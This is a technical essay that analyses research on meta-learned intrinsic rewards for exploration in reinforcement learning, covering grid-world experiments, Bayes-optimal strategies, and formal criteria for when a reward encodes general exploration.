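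Exploration is particularly prone to this problem because it can lower reward at first and raise it only later. If a learned reward makes an agent stop exploring early, stopping may be the best thing to do in the training tasks, or the outer loop may have missed the later benefits of continuing. Inspecting the reward's outputs won't distinguish these explanations, but retraining with a longer window might.

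*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) found that a longer window reduces bias but increases variance. It also examined a separate source of bias, which arises because some estimators treat the data for later updates as fixed, even though a change in the reward changes the policy that collects them. The formula of Zheng and colleagues accounts for this effect within the window, because it multiplies the gradient for each action by all the extrinsic return that follows, including the return after later policy updates.

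The procedure also takes a lot of experience. Zheng and colleagues updated the reward network 200,000 times, and each update used 40 steps from each of 64 parallel lifetimes. That is about 500 million steps in the four rooms, to learn a reward for agents that live for at most 20,000 steps.

The finished reward function is fairly easy to study because it is a small network with fixed weights that always gives the same reward for the same history. An investigator can write a history in which, for example, an agent finds the goal in episode 12 and then enters a new room, and record the intrinsic reward and the values of the LSTM's 64 memory units at every step. Running the value function on the same history gives the outer loop's estimate of the extrinsic return that would follow.

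### Treating the learner as a black box

Some researchers avoid the meta-gradient by mutating the weights and keeping the best variants, or by searching over short programs that compute a reward. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) instead makes the reward function an agent, trained with PPO. This agent observes the steps of the learner's experience, its action at each step is the intrinsic reward that the learner receives, and its own reward is the extrinsic return that the learner earns. Because the learner's updates are part of the reward agent's environment, no one has to differentiate through them.

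The black-box method allows a more complicated learner. The learner is also a PPO agent, and each time it updates its policy it makes 64 passes over its data in 16 batches, or 1,024 small gradient steps. Computing a meta-gradient would require backpropagating through all of them. The black-box method would even work with a learner that used the intrinsic reward in a non-differentiable way.

The disadvantage is noise, and Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that meta-gradients can give a lower-variance signal. The two-action example illustrates how large the difference can be. The reward agent learns by randomly varying its outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the start of training, and observing the extrinsic return. If it sets x₁ to 0.2, the learner's chance of picking action 1 becomes 0.5125, and if it sets x₁ to −0.2, the chance becomes 0.4875. Each trial returns only 0 or 1,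 so it would take about 3,200 trials of each kind before the difference reached two standard errors. Meta-gradients apply the chain rule to the learner's known update rule, so the effect of x₁ on the policy doesn't have to be discovered by trial and error. Pappalardo and colleagues haven't compared the two approaches in practice, and list this as future work.

Their lifetimes are also very short. In the simulated robot-arm tasks, the learner updates its policy only twice, each time on four episodes of 500 steps. Each update of the reward agent uses 30 such lifetimes. An intrinsic reward can't affect the learner's behaviour until the next policy update, so the outer algorithm ignores any extrinsic reward that arrives before then. It also traces the effect of the reward network's memory back through only 400 steps, less than one episode. Because the intrinsic reward can change the learner's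 behaviour only twice, the experiments can't show whether the method would find a reward that sustains exploration over hundreds of episodes and then ends it.

The outer loop in these experiments uses a frequent, hand-designed extrinsic reward, while the reward network receives only a sparse signal of success or failure. The trained reward can therefore be used in tasks that have no detailed reward. But some of what it encodes comes from the people who designed the detailed rewards for the training tasks.

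Unlike the deterministic network of Zheng and colleagues, the reward network of Pappalardo and colleagues outputs a normal distribution over rewards at each step. Pappalardo and colleagues use its mean when they evaluate the network. A narrow distribution at some step may indicate that the exact reward there mattered for the extrinsic return, but this is only a rough guide because the training objective also includes a small bonus for wide distributions. The network's inputs include the probability that the learner gave to the action it took, so the reward can depend on the learner's confidence. Anyone who writes a scripted history for this network also has to make up these probabilities, and their choices may affect the rewards.

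## What did learned rewards appear to encode in experiments?

Zheng and colleagues studied their trained reward networks in four grid worlds: the four rooms, which they call Empty Rooms, and the three other worlds from the previous section. According to their conference slides, they designed tasks with specific regularities, trained a reward function over many lifetimes, then froze it and analysed it on a new lifetime. They therefore knew in advance what there was to learn. This is a good test of whether the outer loop picks up a regularity built into the tasks, but a weaker test of what the network learned, because several different rules can exploit the same regularity.

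| World | Episodes in a lifetime | What differs between lifetimes | What every lifetime shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty Rooms | 200 | The goal's cell | One goal, the same walls, the same starting cell |
| Random ABC | 50 | The values of objects A, B and C | The range each value comes from |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | The values of boxes A, B and C | The ranges, and the need for a key |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | At most, whether A or C is good at the start | B's value, and a swap of A and C every 250 episodes |

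In each world, the researchers trained new agents on the learned reward and compared them with two sets of baseline agents. One set used the extrinsic reward alone, to maximise either episode or lifetime return, and the other used the extrinsic reward plus a count or ICM bonus. The learning curves average 30 seeds. The learned reward comes from 200,000 outer updates in the same kind of world, whereas the baselines carry nothing from one lifetime to the next. A better curve for the learned reward therefore shows that the earlier experience helped, but not that the learned reward is a better kind of curiosity than a count bonus.

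### One hidden goal

In Empty Rooms, new agents learned more efficiently from the learned reward than from the extrinsic reward or the count bonus. Zheng and colleagues illustrate why by showing an agent's first 3,000 steps under each reward. With the learned reward, an agent that hasn't found the goal visits many locations, and an agent that finds it early keeps going back to it. They conclude that curiosity about uncertain states can emerge when many different states might be rewarding, and that the reward also encoded that there is only one goal.

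The trouble is that a reward for new cells and a reward for cells that might hold the goal would rank every cell the same way in this world, because the goal is equally likely to be in any cell. If the agent had visited 60 of 100 cells without finding the goal, each of those 60 would have no chance of holding it and each of the other 40 would have a 1 in 40 chance. The rankings would differ if the goal were usually in one particular room, but that never happened in training.

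The network could also have learned a still narrower rule. The walls and the starting cell never change, so it could have stored a fixed tour of the rooms and rewarded each stage in turn until an extrinsic reward arrived. It would then need to remember how far the tour had got and whether the agent had found the goal, but not which cells the agent had visited. The picture can't exclude this, because an agent on a fixed tour also visits many locations. If the agent fails in every episode shown, the picture covers only 30 of the 200 episodes, so it doesn't show whether the reward would keep the agent searching if it missed the goal on its first tour.

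### Three objects of uncertain value

Random ABC is a single 5-by-5 room with three objects. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after 10 steps. At the start of each lifetime, the experimenters draw A's value uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0 and C's from 0 to 0.5. As a benchmark, they hand-wrote a strategy that goes to A in the first episode, C in the second, and the better of the two in the remaining 48. Ignoring discounting, this earns an average of about 19.3 per lifetime, compared with 12.5 for always going to C.

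Agents with the learned reward came close to this benchmark. To show how, Zheng and colleagues examined a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1, and added up the intrinsic reward along a walk to each object. In the first episode, the reward favoured A. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had already visited A, and A if the agent had already visited C. In the third, it favoured A in both cases. The agent received negative intrinsic rewards for visiting B throughout. The researchers take this as a sign that avoidance and curiosity about uncertain objects can both emerge.

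The reward seems to encourage visits to objects that might turn out to be the best, rather than to uncertain objects in general. B and C are equally uncertain, since both ranges are 0.5 wide, but the reward discourages visits to B, which can never be better than C, and encourages visits to C. This rule is more useful than seeking uncertainty, and a count bonus can't express it.

But the network may not estimate uncertainty at all. A, B and C keep the same roles in every lifetime, so the fixed rule "try A and C once each, then return to the better one, and never go to B" would produce the same pattern. This rule is the hand-written benchmark, and it would not help with a new object D.

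The picture doesn't even show that the reward compares A with C, because in the pictured lifetime A is both positive and better than C. If the reward instead sent agents back to A whenever A had given anything positive, and to C otherwise, they would earn an average of 0.375 in each later episode, compared with 0.396 if they always returned to the better object. I doubt that anyone could see this difference of about 5 percent in a learning curve that the researchers describe as near-optimal.

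The benchmark isn't a true upper bound, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as one. When A is worth more than 0.5, C can't beat it, so the visit to C is wasted. This happens in a quarter of lifetimes and lowers the return by 0.5 on average when it does. The average loss over all lifetimes is 0.125 out of 19.3, so removing it would have improved the outer loop's objective very little. Still, this is one of the few cases in this world where a reward that encourages trying every promising object would differ from one that encourages stopping when further search can't help.

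### A key and three boxes

Key-Box uses the same three ranges of values for its boxes, and the key is worth 0. The agent, key and boxes start each episode in random positions, so there are more than 3 billion possible states. A lifetime is at most 500,000 steps, so a bonus based on how often the agent had visited each whole state would stay close to its maximum almost everywhere and give little guidance.

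Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. Zheng and colleagues say that the learned reward captures a causal relationship, namely that the agent needs the key to open any box.

They show no picture of the learned reward for this world, so the learning curve is the only evidence. A fixed bonus for picking up the key, followed by the same treatment of the boxes as in Random ABC, would explain the curve. People often add such bonuses by hand, and the bonus doesn't have to represent what the key is for. Because the key is necessary in every episode of every lifetime, nothing in training would distinguish a network that had learned "the key opens boxes" from one that had learned "the key is good". A network with only the second rule would presumably keep rewarding the key even if the boxes were already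 open.

The extrinsic agents may also have failed for a less interesting reason than a hard causal problem. The three boxes are worth 0, −0.25 and 0.25 on average, so opening boxes at random earns an average reward of zero. In half of all lifetimes, an agent that does this earns less than one that opens none, so it learns to avoid the key. The learned reward could help a great deal just by keeping agents going to the key long enough to find out which box is good.

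### Two values that swap

In Non-stationary ABC, one of objects A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes. Object B is always worth −0.5. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than the baselines did. Zheng and colleagues plot one agent's rewards around the swap at episode 500, together with the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A few episodes before the swap, the intrinsic reward turns negative although the agent is still going to the right object. The entropy rises, and the agent adapts quickly to the swap.

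The two-action example in the previous section shows why this helps. An update after the agent picks its more likely action changes the weight θ in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that action. An agent with p = 0.9 therefore unlearns that action ten times as fast as an agent with p = 0.99, and it tries the other action in one episode out of ten instead of one in a hundred. It earns slightly less reward before the swap but recovers faster afterwards.

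The researchers describe the reward as motivating the agent not to commit too firmly, in anticipation of change. A narrower explanation is that the reward tracks when the swap is due. The reward network could do this by counting 250 episodes, since it receives every episode ending and its memory lasts the whole lifetime. It could also respond to a long run of identical successes, which in these lifetimes happens only shortly before a swap. I think the evidence favours the narrower explanation for this world. A reward that encoded general caution about changing environments should keep the policy from committing fully at all times, since a change might come at any moment, but this one made the policy less committed just before the change was due.

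The paper's main text and appendix give different starting rewards for A, which affects how much information the network needs. In the main text, A starts at either 1 or −1, so the network needs at least one extrinsic reward to determine which object is good. In the appendix, A starts at 1 and C at −1. In that case the good object is A, then C, then A, then C in every lifetime, switching every 250 episodes, and a network could give the right intrinsic reward throughout without using the extrinsic reward.

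The timing of the warning may also come partly from the training method. The outer loop traced the effect of a reward through only 20 steps, which is at least two episodes here and probably a few more. An intrinsic reward could get direct credit for better choices after the swap only if the swap fell within those 20 steps. Credit for earlier warnings would have come indirectly, through the lifetime value function. So the warning may come "a few episodes before" the swap because that is the best time to loosen the policy, or only because the outer loop could not easily learn to give it earlier.

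### What the ablations rule out

Zheng and colleagues also tested versions of their method with parts removed. In one, the reward network saw only the current time step instead of the whole lifetime. Its rewards were much less useful, and the researchers call the lifetime history crucial in these worlds. A fixed map of good and bad places, or a fixed table of object values, can't explain the results, because a network without memory could have learned either.

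This result does not show what the memory stores. The tour, the record of which object gave reward and the clock all need memory, but so does a general estimate of what is still uncertain. The result also leaves open a more modest concern about Key-Box, where memory is needed to recall which box was good but may not affect the bonus for the key.

The other change, the single-episode objective, hurt performance in every environment except Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, an agent that tries A and finds that it's worth −0.8 gets a low return for that episode, so the single-episode objective penalizes the intrinsic reward that led it there. The lifetime objective also counts the next 49 episodes, when the agent can use what it learned. In Empty Rooms, a failed search doesn't lower the return, because an episode without the goal returns zero whatever the agent does, and a successful search is rewarded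 in the same episode. That probably explains why the lifetime objective added little there. It also means that an agent can appear to sacrifice reward for information when its search didn't reduce its return.

All the pictures come from selected trajectories: two kinds of lifetime in Empty Rooms, one set of values in Random ABC, and one of three swaps in Non-stationary ABC. Zheng and colleagues didn't intervene on the network, although a frozen reward function makes such tests easy. For example, they didn't move a swap to episode 300, put a second goal in the last room, or overwrite the network's memory to see what changed. Their slides list the toy domains as a limitation, but I think the lack of interventions matters more for the question of what the reward encodes.

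### Does the exploration come from the reward?

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) argue in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that an agent can learn to explore without any exploration incentive, which challenges my assumption so far that exploration comes from the reward. They propose three conditions: the task recurs, so information stays useful; the agent has a memory; and learning connects early information-gathering to later payoffs.

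They tested this on a bandit and on Frozen Lake. In the bandit, the agent chooses between three levers with unknown chances of giving a reward. Frozen Lake is a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that gives a larger reward the sooner the agent reaches it. After each episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to predict the value of each action from a record of recent play. It always chose the action with the highest predicted value. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent that knows the answer.

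| What they varied | Setting | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean episodes per task | 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| | 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| | 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory, in tokens | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| | 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| | 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| | 32 | −0.05 | not reported |

With 30 episodes per task, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.61. Thompson sampling is a standard exploration method that draws a random guess about each lever from the agent's current beliefs and picks the lever with the best guess. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or without memory.

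The scores in the table show that exploration stops helping when tasks don't recur, but they don't quite show that the agent stops exploring. In a bandit with a new task every episode, the agent can never use what it learns, so a perfect explorer would also score about 0. We would need a record of the agent's choices to tell whether it stops exploring.

The third condition was less necessary than the researchers expected. When they trained the agent to maximize reward only within the current episode, it did about as well in the bandit but fell from 0.67 to 0.41 in Frozen Lake. They suggest that the agent behaves as if it were sampling from its beliefs, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling, though they say this mechanism has no theoretical support yet. Some of the randomness may come from their set-up. They filled the agent's memory with different random play before each trial, then measured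 how much its choices varied across trials. An agent that always picks its top-valued action can still choose differently across trials because its memory starts out different.

Despite these reservations, the three conditions describe the experiments of Zheng and colleagues rather well. The goal stays fixed for 200 episodes, the reward network has a memory that lasts a lifetime, and the outer loop maximises lifetime return. On this view, the reward lets a network with memory steer a policy without one, and one would expect any system trained under those conditions to learn a reward that encourages exploration. The ablations also agree fairly well, since memory was crucial in both studies and the long horizon mattered in only some tasks.

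In the worlds Zheng and colleagues tested, exploration didn't need an intrinsic reward. They compared their learned reward with RL², which has no intrinsic reward and instead puts the memory in the policy, trained across lifetimes to maximise lifetime return. RL² did better, partly because its policy has already learned how to move around a grid, though the learned reward reached a similar level in the end. The learned reward also beat MAML, which learns only a good starting point for the policy. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as a version of RL² with the parameters split between a policy and a reward. The case for keeping the knowledge in a reward therefore depends on whether new kinds of agent can reuse it.

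For a new agent with a random policy, exploration in Zheng and colleagues' worlds comes from the reward because it has no other source. How much exploration the reward encourages depends on the task distribution. In a Random ABC lifetime of only two episodes, the best plan would be to go to C twice, which would earn 0.5. Trying A first and then choosing would earn about 0.39. An outer loop trained on such lifetimes ought to produce a reward that discourages A as well as B, which might seem too cautious to an investigator who saw only the reward.

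Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this effect in agents with recurrent memory, without learned rewards. They found that fixed, non-adaptive behaviour was optimal when the best policy varied little between tasks or when learning the best strategy took too long. According to a summary of the result in the review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), agents with short lifetimes should settle for small rewards that are easy to find, and agents with long lifetimes should spend time exploring. Lange and Sprekeler also found that the best behaviour can change abruptly with lifetime and task complexity, so different random seeds may lead training to very different results. If the 30 seeds of Zheng and colleagues were 30 agents that learned from a single reward network, the curves can't show whether another outer run would have found the same reward.

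Rentschler and Roberts suggest that designers should focus less on exploration bonuses and more on memory. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They combined two hand-designed bonuses, E3B and NovelD, with five kinds of memory and a memoryless control. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error. The path stays the same, but each wrong step sends the agent back. Without a bonus, no agent succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. With E3B, the two best architectures reached 56 and 63 percent, the two older recurrent networks hardly improved, and the memoryless agent's success rate fell from 6 percent to zero. When they added a small, avoidable penalty for wrong steps, every agent without a bonus had a success rate of zero, and either bonus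 got the agents with memory moving again.

The two studies may disagree because they obtained their training data differently. Rentschler and Roberts trained on play generated in advance with uniformly random actions, so the data covered the options whether or not the agent would have chosen them. The agents of Malegaonkar and colleagues collected their own data, and an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to put in its memory. The outer loop of Zheng and colleagues is in between, because it learns from agents that start each lifetime acting at random, in worlds small enough for random moves to reach a reward fairly often. If random moves almost never reached a reward, the outer loop would also receive almost no extrinsic reward, and it could learn little about whether exploring is worthwhile.

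## What would show that a reward encodes exploration in general?

The published results on learned rewards fit a fixed tour of the rooms, a counter that runs to 250 episodes and the rule "try A, then C" about as well as they fit curiosity. Choosing between these explanations requires a definition of exploration that a reward could fail to meet.

A reward network might encode stored facts, a fitted rule, or a general rule. Stored facts are particular contents of the training tasks tied to a few triggers, such as "never go to B". A fitted rule uses what the agent has seen so far and the range of training tasks to give good guidance in every lifetime that the training distribution can produce, including rare ones. A general rule also gives good guidance in tasks that the training distribution can't produce.

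In Random ABC, A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The three hypotheses predict different guidance only after certain histories.

| What the agent has seen | Stored facts | Fitted rule | General rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gave −0.3, C gave 0.2 | Back to C | Back to C | Back to C |
| A gave 0.6, C untried | On to C | Back to A | On to C, if C can be worth more than 0.6 in the wider set of tasks |
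| B gave 0.8 on a chance visit | Stay away from B | Undetermined, because this never happens in training | Treat B as the object to beat |

Most training lifetimes resemble the top row, so a learning curve averaged over them says little about which hypothesis is right.

No general exploration rule is right for every task. Suppose that A gives 0.45 in the first episode. In Random ABC the agent should go back to A, which will earn 22.05 over the remaining 49 episodes, against an expected 21.97 if it tries C first. If C's value could instead be anything from 0 to 1, the expected total from trying C first would be about 29.4. A reward function that depends only on the history returns the same values in both cases, because the history is the same, so its guidance must be wrong in one of them. A general rule can only be right on average over some wider distribution of tasks, and anyone who claims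 that a reward encodes such a rule has to name that distribution.

### The best possible play in Random ABC

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats learning as a decision problem. The state is the agent's physical state together with everything it has observed, and a learning algorithm is a policy that picks actions based on that state. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected lifetime return, given the task distribution. Random ABC is small enough that we can work out this policy by hand if we ignore discounting and assume that the agent can walk to any object.

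The strategy that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand tries A, then C, and then keeps the better one. What the better one is worth depends on A:

- In half of all lifetimes A is negative, so C is better and gives 0.25 on average.
- In a quarter, A lies between 0 and 0.5. Both values are then uniform over the same range, and the larger of the two averages 1/3.
- In the remaining quarter, A is above 0.5 and averages 0.75.

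The mean is ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × ⅓ + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.3958. The lifetime total is therefore 0 + 0.25 + 48 × 0.3958 = 19.25.

This strategy wastes its visit to C whenever A is above 0.5. Skipping C in those lifetimes raises the total to 19.375.

Even that isn't quite the optimum. Suppose that A gave a value a between 0 and 0.5. Going back to A for the remaining 49 episodes earns 49a. Trying C once and then keeping the better object earns

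$$0.25 + 48\,(a^2 + 0.25) = 12.25 + 48a^2$$

on average, because a² + 0.25 is the mean of the larger of a and C. The first amount is bigger once a exceeds 7/16, or 0.4375. Between 7/16 and 0.5, C might still be better than A, but the chance is too small to be worth an episode. An agent that skips C whenever A is above 7/16 earns 19.380, and no strategy does better. Starting with C would earn at most 19.25, since no value of C makes it sensible to leave A untried.

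With m episodes remaining, the threshold is √m / (2(√m + 1)). It would be 3/8 after the first episode of a ten-episode lifetime, and it approaches 0.5 as lifetimes grow. Discounting also lowers the threshold. Zheng and colleagues discounted the outer objective by 0.99 per step. If each visit took four steps, the 49 remaining episodes would count as about 22, and the threshold would be about 0.41 instead of 7/16. A reward trained with that discount could therefore look slightly wrong when compared with the undiscounted threshold, yet be right for its own objective.

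Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is the return the agent could expect from its physical state if it still had its initial beliefs, and the value of information is what its history adds. For the first episode of Random ABC, the two parts are as follows.

| First visit | Expected reward | Expected value of the information | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
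| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| B | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The information from A is worth 0.40 because an agent that has seen A can expect 19.38 from the next 49 episodes, while an agent with its original beliefs can expect only 18.98. Learning B's value is useless, and learning C's is nearly useless, since the agent will go on to try A whatever C is worth.

If the fitted rule is right, the learned reward in the second episode should favour C when A gave 0.3 and A when A gave 0.6, with the switch near the threshold. Zheng and colleagues pictured only one lifetime, in which A gave 0.2. In that case the fitted rule and the stored sequence "A, then C" both predict C.

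It is better to compare decisions than total return, because different strategies can earn nearly the same return. The hand-written strategy earns 0.13 less than the optimum, a gap of less than 1 percent, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 7/16 adds only about 0.005, or one part in 4,000. Lidayan and colleagues show that an algorithm's expected shortfall from Bayes-optimal behaviour is the sum of what it loses at each decision along its own path. In Random ABC, the hand-written strategy loses return only in the second episode, after a good A. With A at 0.75, for example, staying earns 36.75 and trying C first earns 36.25.

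*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) reports such comparisons for learned policies. The researchers trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for an exact Bayes-optimal solution. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. That is good evidence that an outer loop can find a fitted rule, at least in small problems and when the rule is in a policy. It is hardly evidence for a general rule, because the test tasks came from the training distribution, except that some illustrations ran for 30 steps instead of the usual 20, which the networks handled. For the bandits, the researchers compared the rewards that the trained and Bayes-optimal agents earned, because several policies can be equally optimal. In Random ABC, that measure would put the hand-written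 strategy within 1 percent of the optimum and miss the decision that matters.

Bayes-optimal behaviour can also involve very little exploration. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better, and going to look uses energy. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily enough, the optimal policy is to stay and eat, so one caterpillar in ten never finds the better plant. A reward that encoded this behaviour perfectly would discourage exploration.

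### Reproducing what another agent would have seen

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) judges exploration only by the evidence an agent has collected, regardless of its usefulness. The agent is in one of a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how the environment responds to actions, but it doesn't know which. Roughly, one policy explores at least as well as another if its history can stand in for the history the other would have collected, whichever world is real.

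Standing in has an exact meaning. A decoder is a randomised rule that turns one history into another without any information about which world is real. For each world, one compares the histories that the decoder produces with those that the other policy would really have produced, using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The error in reproducing a target T from evidence E is

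$$\delta(E, T) = \inf_{G} \; \sup_{Q} \; d_{TV}\big(G E(Q),\, T(Q)\big)$$

where G ranges over decoders and Q over worlds. The best decoder therefore counts by its performance in the world that suits it worst. Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every finite stretch of ρ's history, this error goes to zero as π collects more data. If the reverse fails, π explores strictly better.

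The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on, and each button press shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a coin flip. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. The display follows the same known rule in every world, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing about which world it is in.

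An agent that inspected can reproduce the history of any player. Its decoder copies the alarm observations, follows the player's rule for pressing buttons, and flips its own coins for the colours. A player's history can't be used to reproduce the inspecting agent's history. Suppose a player has heard nothing for 1,000 ticks. The alarm may never ring, or it may ring at tick 1,001, and the player's history has the same distribution in both worlds. A decoder that reports "it will ring" with probability p is wrong with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so its worst error is at least 1/2. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later. An agent that inspects with probability s therefore has an error of (1 − s)/2 at every finite time, so only policies that always inspect explore completely.

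Several well-known intrinsic rewards lead an agent that maximises them to skip the inspection:

- The count bonus in the example pays 1/√(N + 1) for an observation seen N times before. In inspection mode almost every later observation is a zero, so the bonus for it dwindles. In play mode the agent keeps collecting several different observations. Over 1,000 steps, inspecting earns at most about 65 and holding down one button at least 85. Every policy with the highest total skips the inspection once the horizon reaches 64 steps.
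- Rewards for prediction error pay for surprise. The colour is a fair coin, so it brings one bit of surprise at every display reading, forever, even to an agent with a perfect forecast.
- Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe. A button press controls one bit of an active display and nothing at all when the display is dark, so the reward favours keeping the display on.

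Viteri and colleagues found similar failures for three other objectives in separate small examples. For instance, the policies that maximise the spread of visits over states all choose an uninformative random state and stay there. The prediction-error result assumes an exact forecaster of the raw observation. The paper doesn't analyse the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which might ignore the colours because its features tend to leave out things the agent neither affects nor is affected by.

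### When do rewards succeed?

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. The agent starts with a prior over possible worlds, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and is rewarded for the change. In the alarm example, all four versions of this reward that Viteri and colleagues tested favour inspection when later rewards are discounted. A second example distinguishes the four versions. It has 16 equally likely worlds, each labelled by four bits, and the agent can see either all four bits at once or three bits one after another and never the fourth.

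| Reward for a change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (sum of squared changes in the root of the probability) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute (sum of absolute changes in probability) | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two can give more reward for learning less, because they add up the length of the path that the beliefs take, and a path with three steps can be longer than a single jump to the answer. In expectation, information gain and the Brier reward each add up to the change in a fixed function of the beliefs between start and finish, so the path doesn't affect the total.

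Viteri and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind give a strictly higher score to every strictly better explorer if the set of worlds is finite, the prior gives every world some probability, and the agent counts later rewards in full. The proof needs the first two conditions because the prior gives only an average over worlds, while the criterion depends on the worst one. If the least likely world has probability 0.01, a decoder with an average error of 0.001 can have an error of at most 0.1 in any world. With infinitely many worlds, there is no smallest probability, so this bound doesn't apply. In the alarm example, an agent that skips the inspection and listens forever gains the same two bits in total as one that inspects, because after a long silence it assigns almost no probability to a later ring. A guarantee for infinitely many worlds is possible only with further assumptions about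 the worlds and the prior.

They also build a score from the reproduction errors that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds. One drawback is that some environments allow no complete exploration, such as a machine that lets the agent read one of two unknown bits and then shuts off. Another is that no algorithm can compute the score in general. A planning study compared an objective built on the same errors with the Brier reward on 22 small sets of worlds. When the test was to reproduce slightly longer histories, the objective won on 18, tied on two and lost on two. The researchers report that they chose this presentation after seeing the cases, and that an earlier benchmark with a criterion fixed in advance produced no wins over the Brier reward. The reproduction criterion looks more useful as a definition than as a training signal.

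Sometimes the right reward can be derived from the problem itself. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trains agents across many tasks to work out which of several hypotheses is true. With a fixed budget of observations, the agent's only reward comes at the end and equals the posterior probability of its most likely hypothesis. The paper proves that any optimal policy for this reward is also optimal for the original problem. Because the designers derived the reward from the list of hypotheses and the budget, no outer loop is needed to learn it. Learned rewards are interesting mainly for problems where nobody can write such a list.

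### Bonuses that vanish when there is nothing left to learn

An exploration reward ought to stop once the agent has learned what it can. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for information gain. Before the agent acts, its expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG}(s, a) = H\big[p(s' \mid s, a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(s' \mid s, a; \theta)]\big]$$

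Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, s′ is the next state and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ. For the coloured display both terms are one bit, so the bonus is zero from the first press, whereas a prediction-error reward would stay positive.

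The proof assumes that the next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus random noise, that the agent's prior doesn't rule out the true function, and that enough data can distinguish the true function from others. Under these assumptions, the bonus shrinks to zero, and the value of each state under the combined reward approaches its value under the task's own reward. For a fairly smooth function of two variables (smoothness of order 2), the bonus shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/3) after n observations, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Halving a count bonus of 1/√N takes four times as many visits.

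This has to be adapted for the rewards of Zheng and colleagues, because their agents train on the learned reward alone. If that reward faded to zero, nothing would lead the agent back to the goal. Instead, the behaviour that the learned reward favours has to converge to the behaviour that earns the most extrinsic reward. The learned reward seems to meet this requirement in Empty Rooms, since it stops encouraging the agent to visit new cells once the agent has found the goal. But stopping then is right only because no training world had a second goal. If a second goal appears, a prior that rules it out violates the proof's assumption about the prior, and the proof no longer applies.

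Fading the bonus would be a mistake in Non-stationary ABC. The proof assumes that the environment's parameters stay fixed, but in this environment two objects swap values every 250 episodes. A bonus that had vanished by episode 200 would do nothing to prepare the agent for the swap, whereas the learned reward made the policy more random just before it. An agent whose model included the swaps wouldn't need the bonus to return, but it would have to plan for them.

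### Holding a learned reward to these tests

The tests give different results on Random ABC. Suppose for simplicity that B can be worth only 0 or −0.5. A Bayes-optimal agent never visits B, so its history can't be used to reconstruct that of an agent that does, and a decoder would have to guess with an error of 1/2. An agent that tried all three objects before settling would explore strictly better in the sense of Viteri and colleagues, but would earn about 18.6, some 0.8 less than the optimum. An outer loop that maximises lifetime return should therefore produce a reward that fails their test, and the one that Zheng and colleagues trained did discourage visits to B. A new agent that moves at random may still reach B before the reward has had much effect. Failing the test here is expected of a good fitted rule, and would be a defect only if the agent later faced tasks in which B mattered.

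A larger omission is speed. The history-reproduction criterion sets no deadline, so an agent that tries every object in its first three episodes scores the same as one that takes 3,000, yet outer loops select rewards largely for making agents learn faster. Learned rewards raise a second problem because Viteri and colleagues, as they acknowledge, analyse exact optimisation and not learning. Their results describe policies that maximise a reward perfectly, but the reward network trained with agents that follow a policy gradient for a limited number of steps. A perfect maximiser might find histories that no training agent produced, where the network's outputs mean very little. It would be fairer to apply the criterion to the histories that ordinary agents collect when they train on the reward.

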